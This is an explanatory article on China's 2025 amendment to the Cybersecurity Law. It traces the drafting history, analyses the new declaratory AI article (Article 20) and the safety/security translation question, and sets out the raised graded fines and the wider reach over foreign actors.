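# China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendment and Its Provisions on Artificial Intelligence

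## The Cybersecurity Law and how it came to be amended

The Cybersecurity Law is China's basic statute on the security of computer networks. It was adopted in 2016 by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most Chinese laws between the yearly sessions of the full congress. On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the law for the first time, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment adds the law's first article on artificial intelligence. It also raises fines, grades them by the harm done, and widens the clause that lets the authorities act against people and organisations abroad.

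*China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists AI first among the amendment's contents. The bill had been about fines for three years, however, and the AI article was added only in the final weeks of drafting.

### The law of 2016

The Standing Committee passed the original law on 7 November 2016 by 154 votes to none, with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a timeline from a website that follows Chinese legislation. The law took effect on 1 June 2017 and covers building, running, maintaining and using networks in mainland China. It does not apply in Hong Kong or Macao, according to a translators' note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, an English version of the amended text from a research centre at Georgetown University.

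Most of the duties fall on "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or runs a network or provides services over one. This includes nearly every online company, and it included companies with public chatbots long before the law mentioned AI. DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a Stanford translation of the 2016 text, lists the duties in full. Operators must name a person responsible for security, guard against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. They must also have an emergency plan and report incidents. Those that offer internet access, messaging or publishing must check their users' real identities. All operators must help the police and state security agencies with investigations.

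Operators of critical information infrastructure have heavier duties. This infrastructure includes the networks behind power, water, finance, transport and e-government, whose failure would seriously harm national security or the public. Operators must vet key staff, test their security every year, and undergo a national security review before buying equipment that might affect national security. They must also store personal information and "important data" in mainland China. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) recounts that American companies and officials complained about the storage rule, and that Apple built a data centre in Guizhou province to comply with it. The 2025 amendment leaves the rule unchanged.

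The penalties for all these duties were modest. *简评《关于修改〈中华人民共和国网络安全法〉的决定（征求意见稿）》* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2022), a law-firm commentary, sets them out article by article. An operator that neglected its basic security duties first got a warning. The authorities could fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan only if it refused to correct the fault or if harm followed. The range for critical infrastructure was 100,000 to 1 million yuan. One duty, to have certain network equipment certified before selling it, carried no penalty.

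Two laws passed in 2021 allow much larger fines. The Data Security Law allows up to 10 million yuan for violations with serious consequences, and the Personal Information Protection Law allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. Mayer Brown's *China Proposes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025) compares the three maximum fines and notes that one regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), enforces all three laws. The CAC could therefore fine a company fifty times as much for mishandling personal data as for leaving critical infrastructure open to attack. The laws also overlapped. Duan and colleagues explain that before November 2021, regulators punished privacy violations mainly under the Cybersecurity Law. After that date, the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law set different penalties for the same conduct.

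### How Chinese legal texts rank

Laws rank highest in ordinary Chinese legislation, and only the NPC and its Standing Committee can pass them. The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国网络安全法* (2016), the Cybersecurity Law, is labeled 法律 ("law"). Regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below laws, and departmental rules from ministries and regulators such as the CAC rank below those regulations. All three bind companies, but lower texts must stay within the limits set by higher ones.

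The rules on critical infrastructure show how the levels work together. The law names the sectors and leaves their exact scope to the State Council (Article 33, old 31). The State Council issued regulations on protecting such infrastructure, Order No. 745. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's *关于《北京市公安局网络安全管理行政处罚裁量基准（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*, a note on how the police set penalties, cites the order as a basis for fines. The detailed rules for the national security review of purchases are one level further down, in measures written by the CAC. The CAC's 2021 draft revision of these measures, available in English as DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised, Draft for Comment)* (2021), begins by listing the national laws on which they are based.

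The State Council issues fairly few regulations. The Standing Committee, which checks them for errors, received 50 in 2025 among 2,309 documents of all kinds, according to *关于２０２５年备案审查工作情况的报告* (2025). This is the yearly report on that checking by the NPCSC Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's legal staff. Most of China's binding rules on AI are departmental rules, the lowest of the three levels. An article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law ranks two levels above them, regardless of how little it requires.

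### Two drafts from the regulator

The CAC published its first draft amendment, dated September 12, 2022, and took comments until September 29. Global Law Office's *数据合规时事速递* (2022), a law-firm newsletter, reprints the CAC's explanation and much of the draft. The CAC aimed to align the law with the two data laws and with the Administrative Penalty Law, the general statute on official fines, which the legislature had revised in 2021. All the changes were to the chapter on legal liability.

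The CAC proposed merging four penalty articles into one with three levels of penalty. A first violation would bring a warning or public criticism. Violators that refused to correct the problem, or whose circumstances were serious, would be fined up to 1 million yuan. In "particularly serious" circumstances, authorities at provincial level or above could fine violators between 1 million and 50 million yuan, or up to 5% of the previous year's turnover, and could bar the managers responsible from senior posts. The CAC proposed the same maximum fines for operators that failed to control illegal content. For privacy violations, it proposed replacing the law's own penalties with a reference to other statutes.

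The top fine of 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover matches the one in the Personal Information Protection Law, and Duan and colleagues thought the match was deliberate. Regulators had recently fined the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing $1.2 billion for breaching several data and security laws. China Briefing's *China Solicits Opinions on Amendment to Cybersecurity Law* cites that case but says it was probably an outlier.

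The draft went no further, although the Standing Committee included the amendment in its five-year legislative plan and its yearly plans for 2024 and 2025, according to NPC Observer. The next draft appeared only on 28 March 2025, with comments open until 27 April. The CAC also issued this draft, although Geopolitechs credits it to the NPC. Its top fine was four fifths lower than the previous draft's.

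| | Law of 2016 | CAC draft, September 2022 | CAC draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fixed fine on an operator | 1 million yuan | 50 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Alternative based on turnover | None | Up to 5% of the previous year's turnover | None |
| Highest fine on a responsible manager | 100,000 yuan | 1 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Ground for the top security fine | Refusal to correct, or harm to network security | "Particularly serious" circumstances | Serious damage to the working of critical infrastructure |

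The only explanation available for the lower ceiling comes from the law firm Mayer Brown, which sees 10 million yuan as a better fit with the Data Security Law, whose maximum is the same. That is plausible, since a network failure is more like a data security failure than the misuse of personal details. But the CAC also cited alignment in 2022, for a ceiling five times as high. The two data laws have different ceilings, so alignment could justify either figure. The cut also matters less for privacy cases than the table suggests, because the March draft, like the earlier one, put them under the Personal Information Protection Law, where the 5% fine still applies.

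In the second draft, the CAC also tied the higher fines to specific results, such as a large data leak or the loss of some of an infrastructure system's functions. The 2022 draft had used the looser test of seriousness. *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments*, by Fan and Zhou, covers the other changes, including a clause on leniency for operators that promptly correct minor faults and a penalty of one to three times the illegal earnings for selling uncertified network equipment. The 2016 law already required certification but set no fine for selling equipment without it. Some readers nevertheless mistook the new penalty for a new duty. SESEC's *China Seeks Public Opinions on the Second Amendment to Cybersecurity Law*, a notice for European companies, says the new article makes certification compulsory.

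The title of that notice contains a more common mistake, which is to count the March 2025 text as a second amendment. It was the second draft of the first amendment, because the 2022 draft never became law. Meng, in *Revised Cybersecurity Law Draft*, similarly calls the March text the law's "second public revision". NPC Observer lists only one amendment since 2016, that of October 2025, and the law firm CMS (2025) also describes it as the first.

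### From the first reading to adoption

The Standing Committee gave the bill its first reading at its session of 8–12 September 2025. The bill closely followed the March draft, according to MLex's *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025). China Daily's *High penalties suggested for data breaches* (2025) reports that Wang Ruihe, a deputy director of the Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the case for it. He cited frequent intrusions, cyberattacks and illegal information online, and the need to coordinate the law with related laws and "increase penalties for certain illegal activities". AI was not part of his argument or the draft, and Xinhua's summary of the reading, *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025), does not mention it.

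The legislature then invited public comments. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress closes public consultation on Cybersecurity Law (Draft Amendment)* gives the closing date as 11 October. Meanwhile, the bill went to the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which reworks bills between readings. The committee reviewed the text article by article on 28 September, while the consultation was still open, and CAC officials attended. It met again on 15 October.

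Its report to the Standing Committee, dated 24 October, is the main record of how AI entered the law. Geopolitechs gives it in English. The committee proposed four groups of changes:

- a new article placing cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party;
- a new article on AI;
- a paragraph tying the handling of personal information to the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law;
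- several adjustments to the penalties, among them higher fines for selling uncertified equipment.

The committee attributed the AI proposal to "some Standing Committee members, local authorities, and members of the public", who wanted the law to respond to the technology's rapid development. It gave no names or numbers. It listed "government departments" among those who asked for changes to the penalties, but not in the passage on AI. By this account, the request did not come from the ministries or from the CAC, which had twice drafted the amendment without AI. But such wording is formulaic and shows little about who pressed hardest. According to a digest of his remarks by the consultancy China Policy, Wang Xiang, the spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the AI article as a response to directives from Xi Jinping.

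Wang Xiang had announced the addition at a press conference on 23 October, which Xinhua covered in *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025). The second reading began the next day. The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October, with slight changes to the committee's wording of the AI article. The drafts released for the three public consultations, two by the CAC and one by the legislature, had no AI article. The public could ask for one, and according to the committee some people did, but nobody outside the process had a formal chance to comment on its wording.

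The drafting history of the wider clause on foreign actors is less clear. Fan and Zhou do not list it among the changes in the March draft, and on 24 October the committee did not include it among its main changes.

### The "small incision"

At the same press conference, Wang Xiang described the drafters' method as a "small incision" (小切口), a phrase that appears in CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). China Policy translates it as a "piecemeal approach", which drops the surgical metaphor. The drafters changed the rules on liability and left the rest of the law alone. A full revision would have reopened the definitions, the duties of operators and the division of work among regulators.

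The adopted decision largely fits the description. Ten of its fourteen items concern liability. The basic duties of network operators and the system for protecting critical infrastructure are unchanged from 2016. Many articles have new numbers only because the Standing Committee inserted others ahead of them.

The AI article differs from the amendment's other changes. It is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, away from the penalties, and Wang Xiang mentioned it alongside the "small incision" as a response to a separate need. Duties for AI developers would have required definitions, a regulator and matching penalties, which are hard to add to a bill between its first and second readings. The drafters instead added what Wang Xiang called a "provision of principle" (原则性规定).

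## The new article on AI: what it says and what it requires

Article 20 has two one-sentence paragraphs, both with "the state" as their subject. The first commits the state to supporting AI research, building up data and computing power, improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring and promoting the use of AI. The second concerns the use of AI in cybersecurity. Neither specifies a deadline, a sum of money, a regulator or a type of company.

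### The first paragraph, clause by clause

The paragraph opens with support for basic theory and for "key technologies such as algorithms". Linklaters (2025), a law firm, links this to policies the government was already following, from the Next Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 to the "AI Plus" initiative of 2025. Article 20 does not commit any particular body to spend money on AI, whereas Article 17 (formerly Article 16) requires the State Council and the provincial governments to increase investment in cybersecurity technology.

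The article next covers infrastructure, with training data and computing power as the two examples. The clause gives developers no right to use anyone's data. Article 43 (formerly 41) still applies to a company that trains a model on its users' personal information. The company must obtain consent and may not collect information unrelated to its service, according to CSET's translation of the amended law.

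Under Article 20, the state also "improves AI ethical norms", but the article does not list the norms or make them binding. The AI Application Ethics and Safety Guidelines 1.0, which appeared in 2026, seem to be the kind of document this provision covers. In *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”*, a commentary for a state-run news site, Wei (2026) counts the guidelines among the year's steps in building a system of AI safety governance.

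The clauses on risk are the most likely to worry a company. In CSET's wording, the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision", but Article 20 does not specify who does the monitoring or what they monitor. Assessment could mean a government study of the whole industry or a test of each new model before release. Other parts of the law are fairly clear on these points. The CAC coordinates the collection of information on network threats and the publication of warnings (Article 53, old 51), and it sets up risk assessment mechanisms with other departments (Article 55, old 53). Article 20 also does not assign AI to a supervisor, so the general division of work in Article 9 (old 8) between the CAC, the telecommunications regulator and the police presumably applies.

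The paragraph ends with promoting "the application and healthy development of AI". The word "application" was a late arrival.

### What changed between 24 and 28 October

Geopolitechs translates the Constitution and Law Committee's text of 24 October and the text the Standing Committee adopted on 28 October. CCTV News' report of the 23 October press conference includes the Chinese wording of the draft.

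| | Committee's text | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "strengthen safety risk monitoring and assessment" (加强安全风险监测评估) | "strengthen risk monitoring, assessment" (加强风险监测评估) |
| Supervision | "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision" (创新并加强人工智能安全监管) | "and safety supervision" (和安全监管) |
| Aim | "healthy development" of AI (健康发展) | "application" added (应用和健康发展) |
| Use of AI in cybersecurity | No such paragraph | Second paragraph |

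The legislators dropped the promise to "innovate" in supervision and made the use of AI a goal alongside its development. They also removed the word 安全 ("safety" or "security") before "risk", a change that few English summaries mention.

NPC Observer lists another committee report, dated 27 October, on suggestions for revising the text. Any official reasons for the edits would be in that report, since the 24 October report came before them. On the day of adoption, an official of the Legislative Affairs Commission told reporters in writing that the AI provisions "actively responded to" practical needs, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025). That explains why the article exists, but not why it was edited. It would be rash to infer a softer policy from the missing "innovate", or a bolder one from "application".

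### The second paragraph is mostly from 2016

In the second paragraph, the state supports new methods of managing cybersecurity and the use of "AI and other new technologies" to improve protection. For example, a security team might use a model to spot intrusions in its network logs.

Most of the sentence on using AI for cybersecurity was already law. In DigiChina's translation of the 2016 text, the second paragraph of Article 18 has a nearly identical sentence about "utilizing new network technologies to enhance the level of cybersecurity protection". The 2025 decision deleted that paragraph when it renumbered Article 18 as Article 19, and moved the sentence to Article 20, changing "new network technologies" to "new technologies such as artificial intelligence".

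The text's stated purpose is to improve cybersecurity, whatever the source of the threat, with AI as a tool. Using AI to defend a network against AI-written malware would count, but so would using it against an ordinary virus. Wei goes beyond the text in seeing it as an innovative model of "using AI to govern AI risks" (以AI治理AI风险).

### A declaratory provision

Article 20 is what lawyers call a declaratory clause. It sets out what the state supports or will do, without placing any company or person under a duty backed by a penalty.

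First, every verb in the article has "the state" (国家) as its subject. The article opens with 国家支持, without 应当, the word for "shall" or "must" that Chinese statutes use to impose duties. CSET's translation, "The state supports", is therefore closer than Geopolitechs's "The state shall support", which sounds like an order and can lead English readers to miss how little the wording demands. Much of Chapter II, on the support and promotion of cybersecurity, has the same form. The state "encourages" data protection technology in Article 19 and "provides support" for training in Article 22 (formerly Article 20).

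The second is the penalties in Chapter VI, on legal liability (Articles 61 to 75), where fines attach to breaches of particular numbered articles. Article 61, for example, penalizes operators that neglect their duties under Articles 23 and 27, and operators of critical infrastructure that neglect those under Articles 35, 36, 38 and 40. No penalty article refers to Article 20 or any other article in Chapter II. A few provisions cover violations of the law in general, such as Article 75 (old 74) on civil liability for harm, but a company cannot violate Article 20 because it imposes no duties on companies. Article 74 (old 73) allows discipline for officials who neglect their duties, but someone would first have to show that supporting AI research was a particular official's duty.

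Accounts of the amendment differ on this point more than the text warrants. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) accurately describes Article 20 as "declaring" that the state will support AI research. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (2025), a notice for European businesses, credits the amendment with "introducing a regulatory framework" for AI. A regulatory framework needs at least a regulated party and something that party must do, and Article 20 has neither. Linklaters is more accurate in expecting "heightened regulatory scrutiny", a forecast about regulators that does not depend on a new duty.

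### A chatbot provider that skips a risk assessment

Article 20 commits the state to strengthening risk assessment but places no such duty on companies. A company in Shanghai that released a new version of its public chatbot without assessing the risks would therefore not violate the article.

The Cybersecurity Law does require a risk assessment, the yearly security test in Article 40 (formerly Article 38), but only from operators of critical information infrastructure. A bank might be such an operator, but an ordinary chatbot company is unlikely to be. Even then, the bank would have to test whether its network was secure, not whether its chatbot gave customers dangerous advice.

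Article 23 (formerly Article 21) lists the basic duties of every network operator, and risk assessment is not among them. The last item covers "other obligations", but only those in "laws and administrative regulations", a phrase that excludes departmental rules.

Any duty to assess the chatbot itself would therefore have to come from the departmental rules, chiefly the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. If those measures require an assessment for this kind of service, the company has broken them by not carrying one out, and it would also have broken them by doing the same in 2025, before Article 20 took effect.

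The company could still violate the Cybersecurity Law if skipping the assessment led to a security failure. If it found a security flaw in the chatbot and did not fix it at once, it would violate Article 24 (formerly Article 22). If poor protection let user data leak, Article 23 would apply. Both articles carry fines for poor security, and the fines would be the same for a company that used no AI.

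A real case follows this pattern. In *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, a People's Daily report on the amended law, Jin (2026) describes how regulators penalised a Beijing company for excessive data collection by its app, part of which involved an AI function. The app ran in the background and uploaded records of which other apps its users installed and removed. When users uploaded an AI avatar, it also demanded access to storage it did not need. The regulators found that the app had collected more than the necessary minimum, in breach of the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other laws. They ordered the company to correct the fault, and they warned and fined it.

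### Why the article might matter anyway

Chinese legal scholars have made a reasonable case that a clause can have an effect even if it imposes no duties. Zou (2026), who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in the Guangming Daily article *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* that the amendment puts into statute lessons that had been scattered across separate rules. His examples are the provisions on deep synthesis, which cover AI-generated or altered media such as face swaps, and the interim measures on generative AI. He writes that both had already given equal weight to development and security. In his reading, the legislature neither walled AI off as a danger nor exempted it from regulation as a privileged area.

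Zhao Peng, a professor at the same university, made a similar point to People's Daily in January 2026. According to Jin, Zhao thought the change reflected a wish to encourage innovation while helping the technology fit smoothly into society, so that the law protects the interests of those affected. Fang (2026), in *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革*, goes further and sees the article's treatment of risk as the basic approach of China's future AI governance.

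These sympathetic readings appeared in official newspapers. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of Zou's article, points out that Guangming Daily is a paper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The readings are good evidence of how the authorities would like people to understand the law's new article, but weaker evidence of its legal effect.

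The most legally substantive claim about Article 20 is that it gives departmental rules on AI a basis in statute. Regulators writing such rules can now cite a law that mentions AI by name. But the CAC had already issued rules on deep synthesis and generative AI years before the amendment. Fang's *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* calls the Cybersecurity Law the main higher-law basis for rules on online content, which includes much of what a chatbot produces. The new article probably adds most where the older ones are thin, such as on research ethics or on model risks that have little to do with content or hacking.

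Rules issued since January 2026 offer a way to check this. They include the Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like Interactive AI Services, which cover systems that imitate human company or conversation. A mention of the Cybersecurity Law in a rule's opening article would prove little, because a regulator could have cited the same law in 2023. A duty based on Article 20 that no older article could support would be much better evidence. Wei's commentary covers both the measures and Article 20 but does not link them in this way. It presents the measures as part of the year's progress on AI safety governance and discusses the law separately.

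The principle of pursuing development and security together is a weaker argument for Article 20's importance. By Zou's own account, the departmental rules already contained it, and the explicit wording is in the amended law's new Article 3, which applies it to all cybersecurity work. Zou notes that the Supreme People's Court adopted a similar principle on 7 September 2026, in its opinions on disputes involving AI. He draws specific duties from those opinions and from the rules for labelling AI-generated content, not from Article 20. Under the opinions, courts generally hold a party liable for harm done by AI only if it was at fault. A provider that receives notice of a defamatory output and fails to stop generating it in time is liable for the damage.

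### Safety or security

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" roughly means protection from accidents and harmful effects, and "security" protection from attackers. The difference is large in discussions of AI, where security usually concerns stolen models, poisoned training data and hacking, while safety also covers systems that behave dangerously without an attacker.

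The Chinese word 安全 can mean "security" or "safety", and translators have chosen differently. CSET translates the supervision in Article 20 as "security supervision", while Geopolitechs has "safety supervision". Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) uses both words in one sentence about the draft, "security risk monitoring" and then "AI safety regulations", although the Chinese has 安全 in both places. In China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025), the same risks are "security risks" at the start and "safety risks" further down. An English reader could reasonably think the two words referred to different things.

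The law does not specify which risks Article 20 covers. Article 76 defines cybersecurity (网络安全) as the ability to keep networks running reliably and to protect the integrity, secrecy and availability of their data. The law does not define 安全 alone or artificial intelligence. If the Article 76 definition governs Article 20, the article covers risks that AI poses to networks and data, as well as attacks on AI systems. CSET's introduction leans towards this reading, describing the new language as being about better cybersecurity and more secure AI programs. Linklaters does too, giving as examples attacks on machine learning models and the use of generative AI to produce malicious content or trick people into giving up access.

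The wider reading has some support in the text, which mentions ethical norms, a subject that has little to do with network reliability, in the same sentence as risk monitoring. The adopted version also drops the word 安全 that came before "risk" in the draft, so on its face it lets the state monitor AI risks of any kind. Zou's main examples are frauds that use face swaps and cloned voices. These harm people's finances, reputations and trust, and can succeed without anyone breaking into a network.

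The two readings of Article 20 lead to different results when a model gives a user workable instructions for making a pathogen. The computers it runs on are a "network" under Article 76, which defines the term broadly enough to cover almost any connected equipment that processes information. But the network is working as it should and no data has leaked, so the narrow reading excludes this risk, while the wide reading clearly includes it. The difference doesn't affect any company's duties today, because Article 20 imposes none. It would matter if the CAC relied on the article to require tests for dangerous capabilities, because a company could argue that a cybersecurity law doesn't authorize them.

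## Penalties, reach over foreign actors and other changes

The amendment leaves most of the duties in the 2016 Cybersecurity Law unchanged but allows much larger fines for breaching them. An ordinary company that neglected its network security could previously be fined at most 100,000 yuan. The amended law allows fines of millions of yuan, which apply to AI companies as to any other network operator.

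### The graded fines of Article 61

Article 61 (formerly Article 59) penalizes network operators that neglect their basic duties and critical infrastructure operators that neglect their heavier duties. The table gives the fines in yuan, based on DigiChina's translation of the 2016 text and CSET's translation of the amended text.

| Trigger | Network operator | Critical infrastructure operator | Responsible individual |
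|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of a duty, without further harm | Old: warning only. New: warning and optional fine of 10,000–50,000 | Old: warning only. New: warning and optional fine of 50,000–100,000 | No fine, old or new |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to network security | Old: 10,000–100,000. New: 50,000–500,000 | 100,000–1 million, old and new | Old: 5,000–50,000, or 10,000–100,000 in critical infrastructure. New: 10,000–100,000 |
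| Serious consequences | Old: no such grade. New: 500,000–2 million | Old: no such grade. New: 50,000–200,000 |
| Particularly serious consequences | Old: no such grade. New: 2–10 million | Old: no such grade. New: 200,000–1 million |

Regulators can now fine a company when they first find a fault, even if the company has not refused to fix it and no harm has resulted. For critical infrastructure, the range of fines for refusal or harm is unchanged, so the increase in the maximum fine comes entirely from the two new penalty grades.

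The law gives examples of what triggers those grades. Serious consequences include a large data leak and the loss of some of a critical infrastructure system's functions. Loss of the system's main functions is a particularly serious consequence. Both lists begin with "such as", so regulators can add other cases.

The law also does not define "large". The closest official thresholds are in the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. As the law firm Han Kun explains in 汉坤 (2026), the measures classify a leak of more than 1 million people's data as a "relatively major" incident, more than 10 million as "major" and more than 100 million as "particularly major". A company must report any of these within four hours. The thresholds apply to reporting, not fines, but a regulator might well use them to decide what counts as "large".

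Law firms disagree about the maximum fine for an ordinary company. Reed Smith (2025) puts it at 500,000 yuan and DLA Piper (2025) at 2 million. Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) predicts that it will be 2 million in practice, because the only example for the highest grade involves critical infrastructure. The figure of 500,000 yuan is hard to reconcile with the text, since the two upper grades expressly cover neglect by both ordinary network operators and critical infrastructure operators. The prediction of 2 million is sensible, but the law's penalty article does not limit ordinary companies to that amount. A software supplier that is not a critical infrastructure operator could leave a server unprotected and so give intruders a way into a power grid. If the grid then failed, the wording would allow a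 fine of 10 million yuan.

### Changes to the other penalties

Several neighbouring articles now apply the higher penalty tiers of Article 61. Under Article 62 (old 60), a provider that installs malicious programs or leaves a known flaw in its product unfixed still faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the fault or causes harm. If a large leak follows, the fine rises to the Article 61 level. Article 65 (old 62) covers security testing and the publication of vulnerabilities in breach of national rules. The ordinary maximum fine has risen from 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the higher tiers of Article 61 also apply.

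The new Article 63 punishes the sale of key network equipment or specialised security products that lack the required certification. The authorities confiscate the earnings and add a fine, which is 20,000 to 100,000 yuan if the earnings are below 100,000 yuan and one to five times the earnings if they are higher or equal. A company that made 300,000 yuan from uncertified firewalls would lose that sum and pay between 300,000 and 1.5 million yuan more. The March 2025 draft had capped the fine at three times the earnings. As an example of how such cases could end before the amendment, Jin describes a telecoms operator that won a contract from a provincial tax department, then lost it when the equipment it had offered turned out to be uncertified.

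Article 67 (formerly Article 65) applies when critical infrastructure operators use products that have not passed the national security review. The fine remains one to ten times the purchase price. The authorities can now set a deadline for correction and order the operator to remove any effects on national security.

The largest increase in penalties is for failing to stop the spread of banned content. Network operators must stop transmitting prohibited information when they find it among their users' posts or when regulators tell them to. If they don't, Article 69, which merges the old Article 68 with part of the old Article 69, allows regulators to fine them 50,000 to 500,000 yuan straight away. The fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious, and to between 2 million and 10 million if the effects are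 particularly serious. DLA Piper calls this a twentyfold increase, as the old maximum was 500,000. At the highest level, regulators must also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke a licence. A month offline could easily cost a large platform more than the fine. The draft had made these measures optional, but legislators removed the word "may", according to the committee report translated by Geopolitechs.

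Article 71 replaces the law's own fines for privacy violations, and for critical infrastructure operators that keep or send data abroad, with a reference to "relevant laws and administrative regulations". In practice this mostly means the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law. The Cybersecurity Law's previous fine of up to 500,000 yuan for infrastructure operators that stored data abroad no longer applies.

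The amendment also adds Article 73, which requires regulators to reduce or waive penalties where the Administrative Penalty Law provides for it. According to DLA Piper, the main grounds are that the company undid the harm, acted under coercion, confessed to something the regulators did not know, or cooperated with them. Regulators may waive the penalty altogether for a first offence that did little harm and was promptly corrected. Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026) describes this as a "safe harbor", though not absolute immunity. Even "safe harbor" is generous, because the Administrative Penalty Law already applied to cybersecurity cases and Article 73 adds no grounds of its own.

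Two other new provisions carry no fines. Article 3, on Party leadership, also commits cybersecurity work to Xi Jinping's aim of making China a "cyber power". The new paragraph on personal information in Article 42 (formerly Article 40) only requires network operators to follow laws that already bound them.

### A leak of five million records

Suppose an AI company protects its user database with a weak password, and thieves copy the records of 5 million chatbot users. The company had a turnover of 2 billion yuan last year, earned nothing from the leak and is not a critical infrastructure operator. Regulators consider the leak large and the circumstances serious.

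Under the 2016 text, regulators could treat the leak as a failure of network security or as a violation of the users' privacy, with different fines for each. The amended law puts the security failure in the third row of the Article 61 table. Article 45 of the Data Security Law contains a parallel rule, which the police quote in *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026), a notice on Xinhua's website (新华网). Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, here 100 million.

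| Legal basis | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on a responsible manager (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law of 2016, Article 59 (security) | 10,000–100,000 | 5,000–50,000 |
| Cybersecurity Law of 2016, Article 64 (privacy) | Up to 1 million | 10,000–100,000 |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
| Data Security Law, Article 45 | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
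| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 | Up to 50 million, or up to 100 million by turnover | 100,000–1 million |

The amended Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law set the same fines for a "large data leak" (大量数据泄露), a phrase both laws use. For neglect that causes no harm, the Data Security Law allows fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 yuan under Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law. Article 45 of the Data Security Law also allows fines of 2 to 10 million yuan, the same as the top tier of Article 61, but only for breaches of the rules on "core data", the class most important to national security.

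In this example, the maximum fine under the Personal Information Protection Law is still fifty times that under the Cybersecurity Law. Regulators cannot add the two fines together, because Article 29 of the Administrative Penalty Law forbids fining the same act twice and requires them to use the provision with the higher fine. For a leak of personal data, the higher fine will normally come from the Personal Information Protection Law, so the amendment has hardly changed the maximum fine this company could face.

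The higher fines matter more when the data are not personal. If the thieves had taken the company's source code and contracts, or had shut down its service, the privacy law would not have applied. The old Cybersecurity Law would have capped the fine at 100,000 yuan, compared with 2 million or more under Article 61.

### How regulators punish breaches of the AI rules

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, the main rules for public chatbots, set no fines of their own. As a lawyer points out in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), published in the prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报, they are departmental rules, which can create only light penalties. Article 21 of the measures instead refers regulators to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes. If none of these penalises the breach, regulators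 can warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

The size of the penalty therefore depends on whether the provider has also broken a law. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has no penalty attached, but a chatbot company that leaks data can be fined under Article 61 or the privacy law. One that ignores an order to stop transmitting banned content falls under Article 69. Whether Article 69 covers a chatbot's banned answers before any such order is less clear, because the duty to look for banned content concerns information "published by their users", and a chatbot's answers may not count as such.

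Usually, no statute sets a fine for providers that skip the safety assessment required by the AI rules. Two of the ten cases in a September 2026 CAC notice are examples. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large language models without carrying out the required assessment. The regulator warned the company and ordered it to correct the fault and deal strictly with the staff responsible, but did not fine it. A company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat. It had not labelled the output as AI-generated, either visibly or in the files' metadata, and had not met the assessment requirements. The regulator took the mini-program offline, and the notice mentions no fine.

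Because Article 21 of the AI rules refers to the Cybersecurity Law by name, the higher fines applied to AI providers from 1 January 2026 without any change to those rules. This is probably the amendment's most direct effect on them. The maximum fine for refusing to stop banned content, for example, rose from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan, while the penalty for skipping a safety assessment did not change.

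### Article 77 and foreign actors

The old Article 75 applied to people and organisations abroad that attacked, broke into, disrupted, damaged or otherwise endangered China's critical information infrastructure, but only if they caused serious consequences. The authorities could then pursue them under the law, and the police ministry and other departments could freeze their assets or impose other sanctions.

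Article 77 changes this in two ways. It covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, whether or not critical infrastructure is involved. Serious consequences are now required only for asset freezes and other sanctions, not for legal liability itself. "Abroad" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to a note in CSET's translation.

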